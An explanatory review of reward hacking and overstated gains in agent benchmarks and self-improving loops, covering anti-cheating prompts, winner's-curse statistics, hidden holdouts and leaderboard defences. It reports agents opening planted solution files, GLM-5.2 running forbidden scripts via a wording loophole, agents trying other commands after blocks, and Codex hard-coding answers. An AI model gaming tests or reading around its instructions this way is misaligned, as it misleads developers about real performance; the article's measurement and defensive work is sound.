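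The timer needs similar protection. It should run outside the submitted program, wait for the graphics chip to finish, and include any preparation that a user would have to wait for. Fresh inputs for each run make stored answers useless. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* cites earlier kernel work that varied the initial conditions and estimated running time in several ways. Because speedup also depends on the reference program's time, the reference should be timed on the clean machine, just before or after the new program.

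Blocking individual exploits is less reliable. Rogero recounts that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, where the original fixes are stored, agents tried other commands. A more systematic approach is to attack the scorer before using it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have coding agents audit benchmarks for exploitable weaknesses, guided by eight recurring kinds of flaw. Like Tev's 14 probes, these audits find only the exploits that the attacking agents think of.

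### Telling agents not to cheat

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and its effect is easy to measure. Roth and colleagues ran every task without a warning and with each of four warnings. The mildest said that the environment might contain a flaw and asked the agent to avoid it. The second mentioned an information leak. The third forbade opening solution or test files, and the fourth forbade reading the folder itself. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened the planted files.

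| Model | No warning | Possible flaw | Possible leak | No solutions or tests | Don't read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, the mildest warning cut the rate of cheating roughly in half, and the specific warnings nearly eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often after the mildest warning than with no warning. Roth and colleagues consider the mildest warning the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a specific flaw could fix it. If they are right, a realistic instruction would cut cheating by about half in most of the models tested.

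Earlier results were less encouraging. In METR's June 2025 experiment, which Rogero reproduces, the rate of cheating was 80 percent both without an instruction and when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. It was 70 percent when the prompt used the term "reward hack" and 95 percent when it asked for methods the task's designer probably intended. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests the samples were too small to show that the last prompt increased cheating. The difference from Roth and colleagues' results may be due to newer models, but not opening a folder is also much easier than giving up a shortcut on a hard optimization problem.

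Kouremetis tested a stern prompt that listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of attempts, but eight of the 22 models still passed some exercises by cheating. Those that cheated shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under the stricter prompts. The 1,518 attempts work out to one per model, exercise and prompt, so chance could explain some of the increases. In Prasad's experiment, where the shortcut was a pattern in the data, telling agents not to use shortcuts barely helped.

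The wording of an instruction can also create loopholes. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. After running the solution and test scripts stored there, it reasoned that running a file might be acceptable because the instruction mentioned only reading. Keeping the solution on another machine would have prevented the model from running it.

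## Self-improvement loops that keep whatever scores better

A loop that keeps whatever scores better can keep a change that scored better only by luck, even when no agent can tamper with the scorer. This happened with the robot on the slippery track.

The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model and its training code, but not the file that prepares the data and calculates the score. After each edit, the program trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures how well it predicts text outside its training data. The agent keeps the edit if the prediction error has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version. The error is measured in bits per byte, which allows a fair comparison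 between model designs, as *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* from Garry's List points out.

In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments, according to VentureBeat's *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI*. The error fell from 0.998 to 0.970 bits per byte. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) reports that in a longer run, the agent tried 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped.

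Karpathy then applied those changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* says that the gains added up and transferred to the larger model. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is much better evidence than the falling error in the small model, because the changes were chosen without using the larger model. But Karpathy tested all 20 changes together, so some may have no effect.

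According to Kahn, some critics said this was little more than AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. But both approaches pick winners from many noisy measurements, so they face the same statistical problem.

### From seed 42 to seed 137

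The last improvement on autoresearch's published progress chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. A seed is an arbitrary number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the initial values in a neural network. Changing it shifts the score by chance, and the agent kept the new seed because it happened to score better. In another session, seed 137 didn't help. adlrocha notes that other gains also failed to replicate, and quotes Karpathy's comment that "These things are fragile."

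Researchers knew about lucky seeds well before autoresearch. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard tried up to 10,000 seeds on a standard image-recognition task. Most gave similar results, but seeds that did much better or worse than average were surprisingly easy to find.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation data among the known ways that loops with a single score improve the score without improving the system. In the paper's system, the agent has to record a prediction for each experiment on a card that it can't edit later. If the experiment only changes the seed, an honest prediction would be no change.

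To find out whether the winning code only had a lucky seed, the developer would have to run both versions with several new seeds and compare the averages. Rerunning the winning code wouldn't be enough, because the same seed largely repeats the same random choices.

### A rising curve from useless changes

Suppose an agent proposes changes that have no effect, and each run's score varies around the same true value with standard deviation σ. The loop measures the starting version once, then keeps every change that beats the best score so far. The table shows the average result if the noise is normally distributed.

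| Useless changes tried | Best score above the truth | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6σ | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 4 |
| 700 | 3.1σ | 6 |

If noise gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best score from 100 useless changes will be about 2.5 points too high. The best score never falls, like the running maximum in a record reward, so a chart of it can't show a decline.

The first useless change has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the tenth has a one-in-eleven chance, and the hundredth has about a one-in-a-hundred chance. Records therefore come quickly at first and then slow down, so the curve looks as it would if the agent had made real improvements and found the easy ones first.

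Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in 700 attempts, whereas luck alone would produce about six under these assumptions. This fits the evidence from the larger model that many of the changes were real improvements.

A loop could instead measure the current version again for every comparison. This prevents a single lucky score from remaining the one to beat, but half of all useless changes will still pass. The average measured gain per useless change, counting rejected changes as zero, is 0.56σ, so a developer who adds up the logged gains from 100 such changes will see an apparent improvement of about 56σ.

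### How large the overstatement should be

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best of several noisy estimates to be too high. The term comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates how large this effect should be in keep-if-better loops, then measures it.

In the main experiments, the incumbent is an instruction for a language model. In each generation, a model reads the instruction and four of the mistakes it led to, then writes four new versions. The loop scores the new versions on a selection set of n items and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent.

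A candidate instruction's measured gain is its share of correct answers minus the incumbent's on the same items. Items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the two instructions lead to different results on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.1/n), where n is the number of items. That is 8 percentage points with 16 items and 2 points with 256, so a small selection set can't reliably detect a gain of a few points.

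Hu and Tang split the measured gain of candidate k into three parts:

measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k.

Here Δ_k is the true gain. The shared error c affects every candidate in the generation, because they all face the same incumbent. If the incumbent happens to do badly on these items, all the candidates look better than they are. The last term, η_k, is the candidate's own measurement error. For the candidate with the highest measured gain, the expected overstatement is

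(1 − h²) × σ_w × κ_K + E[c].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- σ_w is the spread of measured gains within a generation. It equals √(s² + e_η²), where s is the standard deviation of the true gains and e_η is the standard deviation of the candidates' own errors.
- h² = s²/σ_w² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between candidates.
- κ_K is the expected value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.
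- E[c] is the average shared error, which is zero if the loop uses new test items.

Suppose the true gains of four candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points and their measurement errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Then σ_w is 5 and h² is 0.36. The top-scoring candidate will measure about 5.2 points above the average candidate, but only 36 percent of that, or 1.9 points, will be real, and the other 3.3 points will be overstatement. With sixteen times as many items, the standard deviation of the errors falls from 4 points to 1, and the overstatement falls from 3.3 points to 0.3.

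If the candidates don't differ, s and h² are zero, and the whole apparent advantage is noise. With 100 candidates, κ_K is about 2.5, so the apparent advantage is about 2.5σ, as in the table of useless changes.

### When a harmful change passes

This formula covers the best-looking candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. When most proposals are harmful, the accepted ones have a larger bias. Suppose a single change truly costs e, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of e. Over all such changes, the average error is zero. But the loop accepts the change only if the error is greater than e, which happens about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the average error is

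e × φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53e,

where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the area to its left. If e is 4 points, an accepted change appears to gain about 2 points while it really loses 4. With four such candidates per generation and independent errors, the loop will accept one about half the time.

If the loop draws new items for every generation, this can happen repeatedly, with real performance falling at each accepted change while the log records only gains.

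Most loops reuse the same selection set, so an incumbent that scored well by luck keeps that score. Suppose the incumbent answered 13 of 16 items correctly but would average only 11 on other sets. A candidate that would average 12 is better, but it needs 14 on this set to replace the incumbent. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It could protect the loop from harmful changes, but it could also keep an incumbent in place that won partly by luck.

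### What happened in real loops

Hu and Tang first ran loops in which they scored every candidate on both the selection set and 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, particularly on TREC, a task that sorts questions into 50 types. Only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites were better than the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

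They then split the held-out items to simulate selection sets of different sizes. With 16 items, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was 1 to 51 percent of its measured advantage. The model predicted these fractions to within 6 percentage points on average, or 3 points when it used the actual distribution of gains instead of a normal curve.

Ordinary loops with small selection sets provide a tougher test. For changes accepted in the first generation, the average overstatement with 16 items was 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. But some predictions for individual datasets were far off, in both directions. On TREC with the smaller model, the overstatement was 1.9 points instead of the predicted 5.9. On Banking77, where the task is to sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories, it was 12.9 instead of 7.0. Each of these averages covers only four to six accepted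 changes.

When the incumbent had already won on the same items, each later change added 5.2 points of overstatement, about half the 9.7 that the model gives for new items. Lock-in would produce this result, though the experiment doesn't prove it was the cause. The errors still accumulated. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points after the tenth.

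Hu and Tang pre-registered the main study, fixing its hypotheses and design before the first run. They used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, new held-out items and eight runs for each condition. The table shows the results after 20 generations. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the "gap" is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
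|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every case except Banking77, where it narrowly missed the threshold. On that task, scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so the apparent progress was entirely manufactured.

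Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks. They make a loop's score more reliable but can't help the loop find improvements the model never proposes.

### Starting from a good instruction

A one-sentence instruction leaves easy improvements for the first rewrite. When Hu and Tang gave the newer Qwen3.5-4B such an instruction, the first generation produced roughly all of the final gain. They therefore ran the loop again from a competent instruction, which left much less room for improvement.

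In the first four runs on each task, scores on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. With 256 selection items, scores rose by 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8. Hu and Tang added four more runs after seeing these results, so their significance tests on the combined runs are exploratory, but selection scores overstated the gains about as much in the new runs.

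This matters for long-running loops. Early on, large real gains can outweigh luck in the scores. Once the current version is good and most changes are harmful or useless, noise makes up a larger share of each apparent gain.

### Two prompt optimizers

The same problem affects tools that developers already use to improve prompts. GEPA rewrites a program's instruction after examining its failures. It reuses one validation set throughout the run and returns the version that scores best on it. MIPROv2 searches for the best instruction in a fixed pool of candidates. Hu and Tang ran both tools with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a larger Qwen model writing the instructions.

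The table shows GEPA's results with 16 validation items. The first three rows use a budget of 1,000 evaluations. In the last two, GEPA started from its own best program and had 2,750 evaluations for TREC and 2,000 for Banking77.

| Task and starting point | Gain on validation items | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple instruction | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, simple instruction | 18.8 | 1.2 |
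| GSM8K, simple instruction | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, best program | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, best program | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation items and a simple starting instruction, the two measures of GEPA's gain differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't improve the programs. Each candidate used more of the evaluation budget, so GEPA had found only three candidates after 1,000 evaluations. Even after 2,250 evaluations, its held-out gain on TREC was 19.0 points with 256 items and 18.5 with 16.

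MIPROv2 did benefit from more items. On TREC, its held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, its chosen programs scored 5 points higher than the original on validation but 1.6 points lower on held-out data.

These results show that a developer who judges progress by the validation score could be badly misled. They don't discredit GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.

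### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If luck lets harmful changes through, the obvious remedy is to demand a larger gain. Hu and Tang derived the ideal threshold for a single decision when the measurement errors are independent:

threshold = −μ × e²/s².

Here μ is the average true gain of the proposals, s is the standard deviation of those gains and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the average proposal loses 3 points, with s = 3 and e = 4, the loop should accept only proposals with a measured gain of more than 3 × 16/9, or about 5.3 points. Accepting every proposal with a positive measured gain is ideal only if the average true gain is zero.

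Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance, which keeps the best candidate after any measured gain, with three stricter rules. The first was a calibrated rule based on the same reasoning, which used estimates of μ and s from earlier runs. The second, select-then-confirm, picked a winner on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The third was a standard significance test.

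None of the three reliably improved results over whole runs. With 16 items, the calibrated rule ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant.

The significance test reduced the real gain on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. With 16 items, a candidate that spoils no answers must correct at least five to pass at the 5 percent level. The smaller model's eight runs accepted 2 changes in total under this test, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance. On Banking77, where there was little to gain, the test accepted no changes and so did no harm.

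The thresholds improved single decisions on new items, mostly by rejecting more changes. Over a whole run on reused items, a current version whose score was raised by luck may already make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks, so an extra threshold can lose more real improvements than it saves. The calibrated rule also depends on its earlier estimates. It did worst on GSM8K, where those estimates came from a single run.

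### An audit with 64 new items

A developer can leave the loop unchanged and correct only the gain it reports. The program scores the starting instruction and the final incumbent on new items that it never uses for selection. Hu and Tang compared this audit with the gain the loop reported in 151 runs with 16 selection items. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight.

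| Source of the estimate | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's 16 selection items | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same scores, adjusted for expected luck | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 new items | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 new items | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 new items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 new items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit that scores two instructions on 64 items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 needed to score the loop's candidates. It removes the upward bias and cuts the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size often can't show whether a loop made a real gain. Detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

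A 64-item audit is also less useful when the selection set is large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own figure had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the audit. Unlike the audit's figure, the loop's was still 1.8 points too high on average.

Hu and Tang studied only written instructions, on tasks where a program can mark answers right or wrong. They didn't test agents or coding tasks, and their largest language model had 27 billion parameters. An agent's results usually vary more from run to run. Other things being equal, their model predicts a larger winner's curse when this variation differs between candidates.

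### Gains in a model that never trained

Some forms of self-improvement, such as self-training, change the model itself. The model attempts problems, and a program selects some of its answers for further training. Researchers often judge the result by counting the problems the model newly solves and those it no longer solves. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested such counts on a frozen model, one that had no further training between evaluations.

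With one answer per problem and no deliberate randomness, the frozen Qwen3-8B appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and lose 9. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together, slightly altering the calculations. Sending requests one at a time reduced the share of problems whose result changed from 8 to 2 percent.

Another common measure is the number of problems that a model couldn't solve before training but can solve afterward. The model tries each problem 128 times before training and 128 times after, and a problem counts as new if the successes go from zero to at least one. By this standard, the frozen model gained 7 of 25 difficult contest problems without any training. Models that trained on their own majority answers gained between 17 and 36 percent of such problems in three runs, which is within the range that the frozen model produced.

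All seven false gains rested on a single correct answer, and requiring two correct answers removed them all in that comparison. But over 110 comparisons of the frozen model with itself, an average of 5.8 percent of the problems still met this stricter requirement. A control can therefore also mislead researchers if they run it only once.

Xu and colleagues instead pooled eleven evaluations of the original model and tested each problem's result against that baseline. By this test, the frozen model showed no gains, but after training on a stronger model's answers, the model improved on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original almost never solved. Three forms of self-training improved at most two of the 22 in any run. Training on the stronger model's answers also raised overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points, so the audit can detect real progress.

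A model's average score can also rise while it fails problems it used to solve. One self-trained model's accuracy rose by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems, but it failed 106 that it had solved before, compared with about 8 for a frozen model. The results come from one model family and only three rounds of training, so longer training might do better.

A frozen control, which rescores an unchanged instruction, wouldn't have revealed the overstatement in Hu and Tang's loops. Their program saved each instruction's answers, so the unchanged instruction would have scored exactly the same on the same 16 items. Detecting luck in the choice of test items requires new items, because repeated runs on the same ones only show chance variation in the model's behaviour.

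### Agents that learn from their own notes

An agent can also try to improve by writing notes after each task and reading them before later ones. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks. It ran each experiment three times, whereas earlier work usually reported a single run.

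On 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points even without notes. With ReasoningBank, the difference was 7.8 points. Across both methods and all the task groups, variation increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, but they are enough to show that a gain of a few points in one run is weak evidence of improvement.

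The order of the tasks mattered more. With the tasks in their usual order, ReasoningBank raised success on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 points over an agent without notes, a difference that chance could explain. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points lower than without notes. The usual order starts with easier tasks, so the agent's early notes are more likely to come from successes.

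Some notes preserved bad habits. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent recorded it as a useful strategy and used it in later tasks. More information about the tasks and the website improved the notes but closed only 31 percent of the performance gap. These agents don't use a keep-if-better rule for their notes, but the effect is similar because a lucky early success can influence everything that follows.

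### Memorising the selection set

In all these cases, apparent progress can arise without any attempt to exploit the test. The problem can be much worse when a coding agent can see the expected answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran a loop like Karpathy's on a real product, an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The agents had to write a program that identifies the recited verses in an automatic transcript and splits the text by verse. The score was the program's error on 258 recordings, so lower was better.

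Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs from the same blank file. Both developed the same general method, but Claude's programs had an average error of 0.078 and Codex's had 0.007. Codex's error was lower largely because it wrote the answers to particular recordings into its code. Its programs contained 19, 39 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. Two of Codex's programs scored better than the official answers, which had an error of about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

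In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out set and told the agents about it. They also removed the expected answers from the error reports and stopped agents from seeing one another's runs. The memorised answers disappeared, and so did Codex's large advantage on the visible recordings.

On the held-out recordings, Codex's general method was better than Claude's at identifying and splitting verses, with an average error of 0.085 compared with 0.121. Its one weakness was that it failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The memorised answers in the first study had hidden a good program, which someone who looked only at the cheating might have discarded. The best program from the second study had about a tenth of the error of the app's hand-built system, and the developers have since put it into use.

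Askarbekuly and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the study can't show which one stopped the memorising. Removing the expected answers may have mattered as much as adding the held-out set, since an agent can't easily copy answers it never sees.

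## Hidden scores and confirmed records

A held-out set can be used to decide what a loop keeps, as well as to audit the loop after it finishes. The agent searches with one score, which it may check as often as it likes, while a second score that it can't see determines what counts as progress. Luck or an exploit that raises the first score won't necessarily raise the second. Hidden tests for code rely on the same separation.

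As with those tests, though, an agent that keeps receiving hidden scores can gradually fit items it has never seen. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example from ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition. By 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

### A leaderboard that repeats itself

Competition organisers had to deal with this problem long before agents ran loops. Participants submit predictions for items whose answers they can't see, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that announces a new score only if it beats the best one by a set margin. They use error rates, so lower is better. Let R be the announced best, which starts at infinity, and let η be the margin. For each submission, the program does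 the following:

1. It measures the submission's error on the hidden items.
2. If the error is below R − η, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and stores it as the new R.
3. It announces R, whether or not R has changed.

Here are five submissions with a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Submission | Measured error | Needed to beat | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | – | 30% |
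| 2 | 29.1% | 28% | 30% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 26% | 28% |
| 5 | 26.3% | 26% | 28% |

The second submission was a little better than the first and the fourth was much worse than the third, but the participant sees the old number repeated in both cases. The fifth may be a real improvement that goes unannounced.

Blum and Hardt demonstrate the benefit with an attack that needs no skill. The attacker answers thousands of yes-or-no questions at random, many times. Some submissions will be right slightly more than half the time, and an ordinary leaderboard shows which ones. Taking a majority vote among them combines their small advantages. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard items, the combined answers scored much better than guessing on the leaderboard, but their error on 8,000 other items stayed near 50 percent. Under the Ladder, a random submission helps the attacker only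 if it sets a clear record, and each record makes the next one less likely. The error announced by the Ladder stayed close to the true error.

### What the bound promises

Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the announced value and the true error of the best submission so far. With k submissions, n hidden items and a suitable margin, they prove that with high probability it is at most

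O(log^(1/3)(kn) / n^(1/3)),

where O hides a constant factor. With 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this bound by about 13 percent. For the ordinary leaderboard under attack, the error grows at least as fast as √(k/n), so the same change multiplies that figure by ten.

The proof counts what a participant could have learned from the announcements. Each new record lowers the announced error by at least η, so with a margin of 5 points the announced error can change only about 20 times. This allows few sequences of announcements, which limits how many different submissions a participant could arrive at by reacting to them. The hidden set only has to be large enough to measure all of those submissions accurately, which is much easier than measuring every submission anyone could invent.

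The guarantee still requires a lot of data because it covers the worst case. By the theorem's formula, it takes about 50,000 items to be 95 percent sure that the announced error is within 10 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions, with a 5-point margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents that pool their results would presumably pose the same problem.

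Overfitting in real competitions is often milder than the worst case. Blum and Hardt rescored the 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the rankings barely changed. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the test suggests that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show that it was needed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a 2019 analysis that found little large-scale overfitting across Kaggle competitions, but also work in which gains shrank on new data, especially with about 1,000 items or fewer. Many self-improvement loops use far fewer than that. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), where the public score came from 103 images, gains of more than about 0.01 tended to carry over to the private images and smaller ones did not.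 This result comes from a single entry.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) protects a hidden set differently, by answering from it only when it disagrees with the visible data. Suppose an analyst submits a model that scores 84 percent on the training set. If the hidden score is within about a point of that, the program returns 84. If the hidden score is 78, the program returns 78 plus a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold is also noisy. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. The number of questions it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size. A loop that overfits at nearly every step would soon use up the budget.

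### Betting on a change

The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit how much information leaks from the hidden set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) instead makes it harder for a lucky change to be accepted. The loop runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same items and ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake that the candidate will win the next remaining item. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first.

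A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of these items on average, so its stake is not expected to grow. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter when the loop stops checking. This guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tries 100 useless changes could still accept up to five on average. The proof also doesn't cover the effect of using the same items to come up with the next candidates, which ZayxShawn leaves to experiment.

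In the experiments, small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) solved problems under an editable instruction. In one set, ZayxShawn planted a harmful sentence in the instruction, so that deleting it would produce a large real gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them brought no gain on fresh problems. PACE accepted only the deletion in each run and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations. However, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well.

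In another set, the models answered with some randomness and no large gain was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72 percent of them useless or harmful, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

Because of this caution, a candidate with no losses needs eight wins, which bring the stake to 25.6. Seven bring it only to 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. If the loop uses each of its 40 items once, it therefore accepts a change only if the change is at least eight answers ahead, which is 20 percent of the set. More items wouldn't always help. A candidate that wins 60 percent of the items where the two versions differ is clearly better, but with bets of half the stake, its stake tends to shrink because a loss cancels more than one win. Smaller bets would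 fix that but slow down decisions.

When ZayxShawn planted a milder sentence, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average and greedy acceptance gained all 18. Most loops are used to find much smaller gains than either of these. This difference in size may be why PACE looks better than the strict rules Hu and Tang tested, which didn't reliably improve whole runs.

### An agent that rewrites a research agent

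*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², the fullest recent test of separate scores. AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as one that trains a model or solves a scheduling puzzle. The agent sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it picks one solution, and the program scores it on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks.

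In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. The new version replaces the old one only if its grade is higher. Every version gets the same budget for a given task, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget.

In the main run, which took eight days, the loop accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that people had developed over two years scored 0.749. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public scores. A loop that selected on public scores might have accepted them.

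The winner's curse also affects the private grade, though. If all 100 versions were equally good, luck alone would produce about four records, and the two other runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement. The size of the rise is better evidence, but if luck gave the grades a standard deviation of 0.01, luck could account for about 0.025 of the 0.075 rise.

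The agent could also affect the grade to some extent. On one task, a bug in the private scoring script made every test case fail if any one of them did. The final agent's code included a patch for this bug. The repair was sensible, but part of the higher grade may come from a change in the measurement. Another accepted mechanism was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, they found it had never changed a choice.

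Tests outside the loop matter more for these reasons. The researchers ran four agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, covering programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) and machine-learning research (FML-Bench). The last column gives the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of graphics-chip tasks.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench | Reward hacking |
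|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 | 55% |
| After rewrite 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 | 39% |
| After rewrite 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 | 39% |

Both rewritten agents clearly beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and luck in the private grade can't explain those gains. The gains after rewrite 47 are much less certain. The private grade kept rising, but only the ALE-Bench score improved by more than the likely error.

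For the last column, each agent wrote fast kernels and saw how much they sped up an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed, or if it sped up the isolated test by more than 2 percent but kept less than half of that gain in the real program. There were 38 cases, so the rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases of reward hacking. The count would include a kernel that happened to suit the test better than the real program, even if the agent hadn't tried to exploit the test. The final agent also adds a reminder to every coding prompt that private data will decide the score, which may explain some of the drop.

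All the outside tests used agents from the main run, so they show that this kind of loop can find real improvements, but not how often it will. The researchers also tested whether an improved agent would be better at running the outer loop, which would allow improvements to compound. Over three runs with each agent, the final grade averaged 0.780 for the agent from rewrite 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent, which the researchers considered inconclusive.

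### Three false gains in a card game

*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes language-model agents that spent 20 days building a program to play Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online card game. The agents wrote a simulator of the game, trained 23 successive versions of the program in the simulator, and tested most of them against people. The system also detected several false gains.

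The largest apparent gain, 23.6 percentage points in the share of first places, came from a search method that copied the current game and played it forward to compare moves. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the search played forward with the cards and battles that would actually come next. When the agents gave each copy a new seed, the gain became a loss of 0.65 points, with an uncertainty of 1.14.

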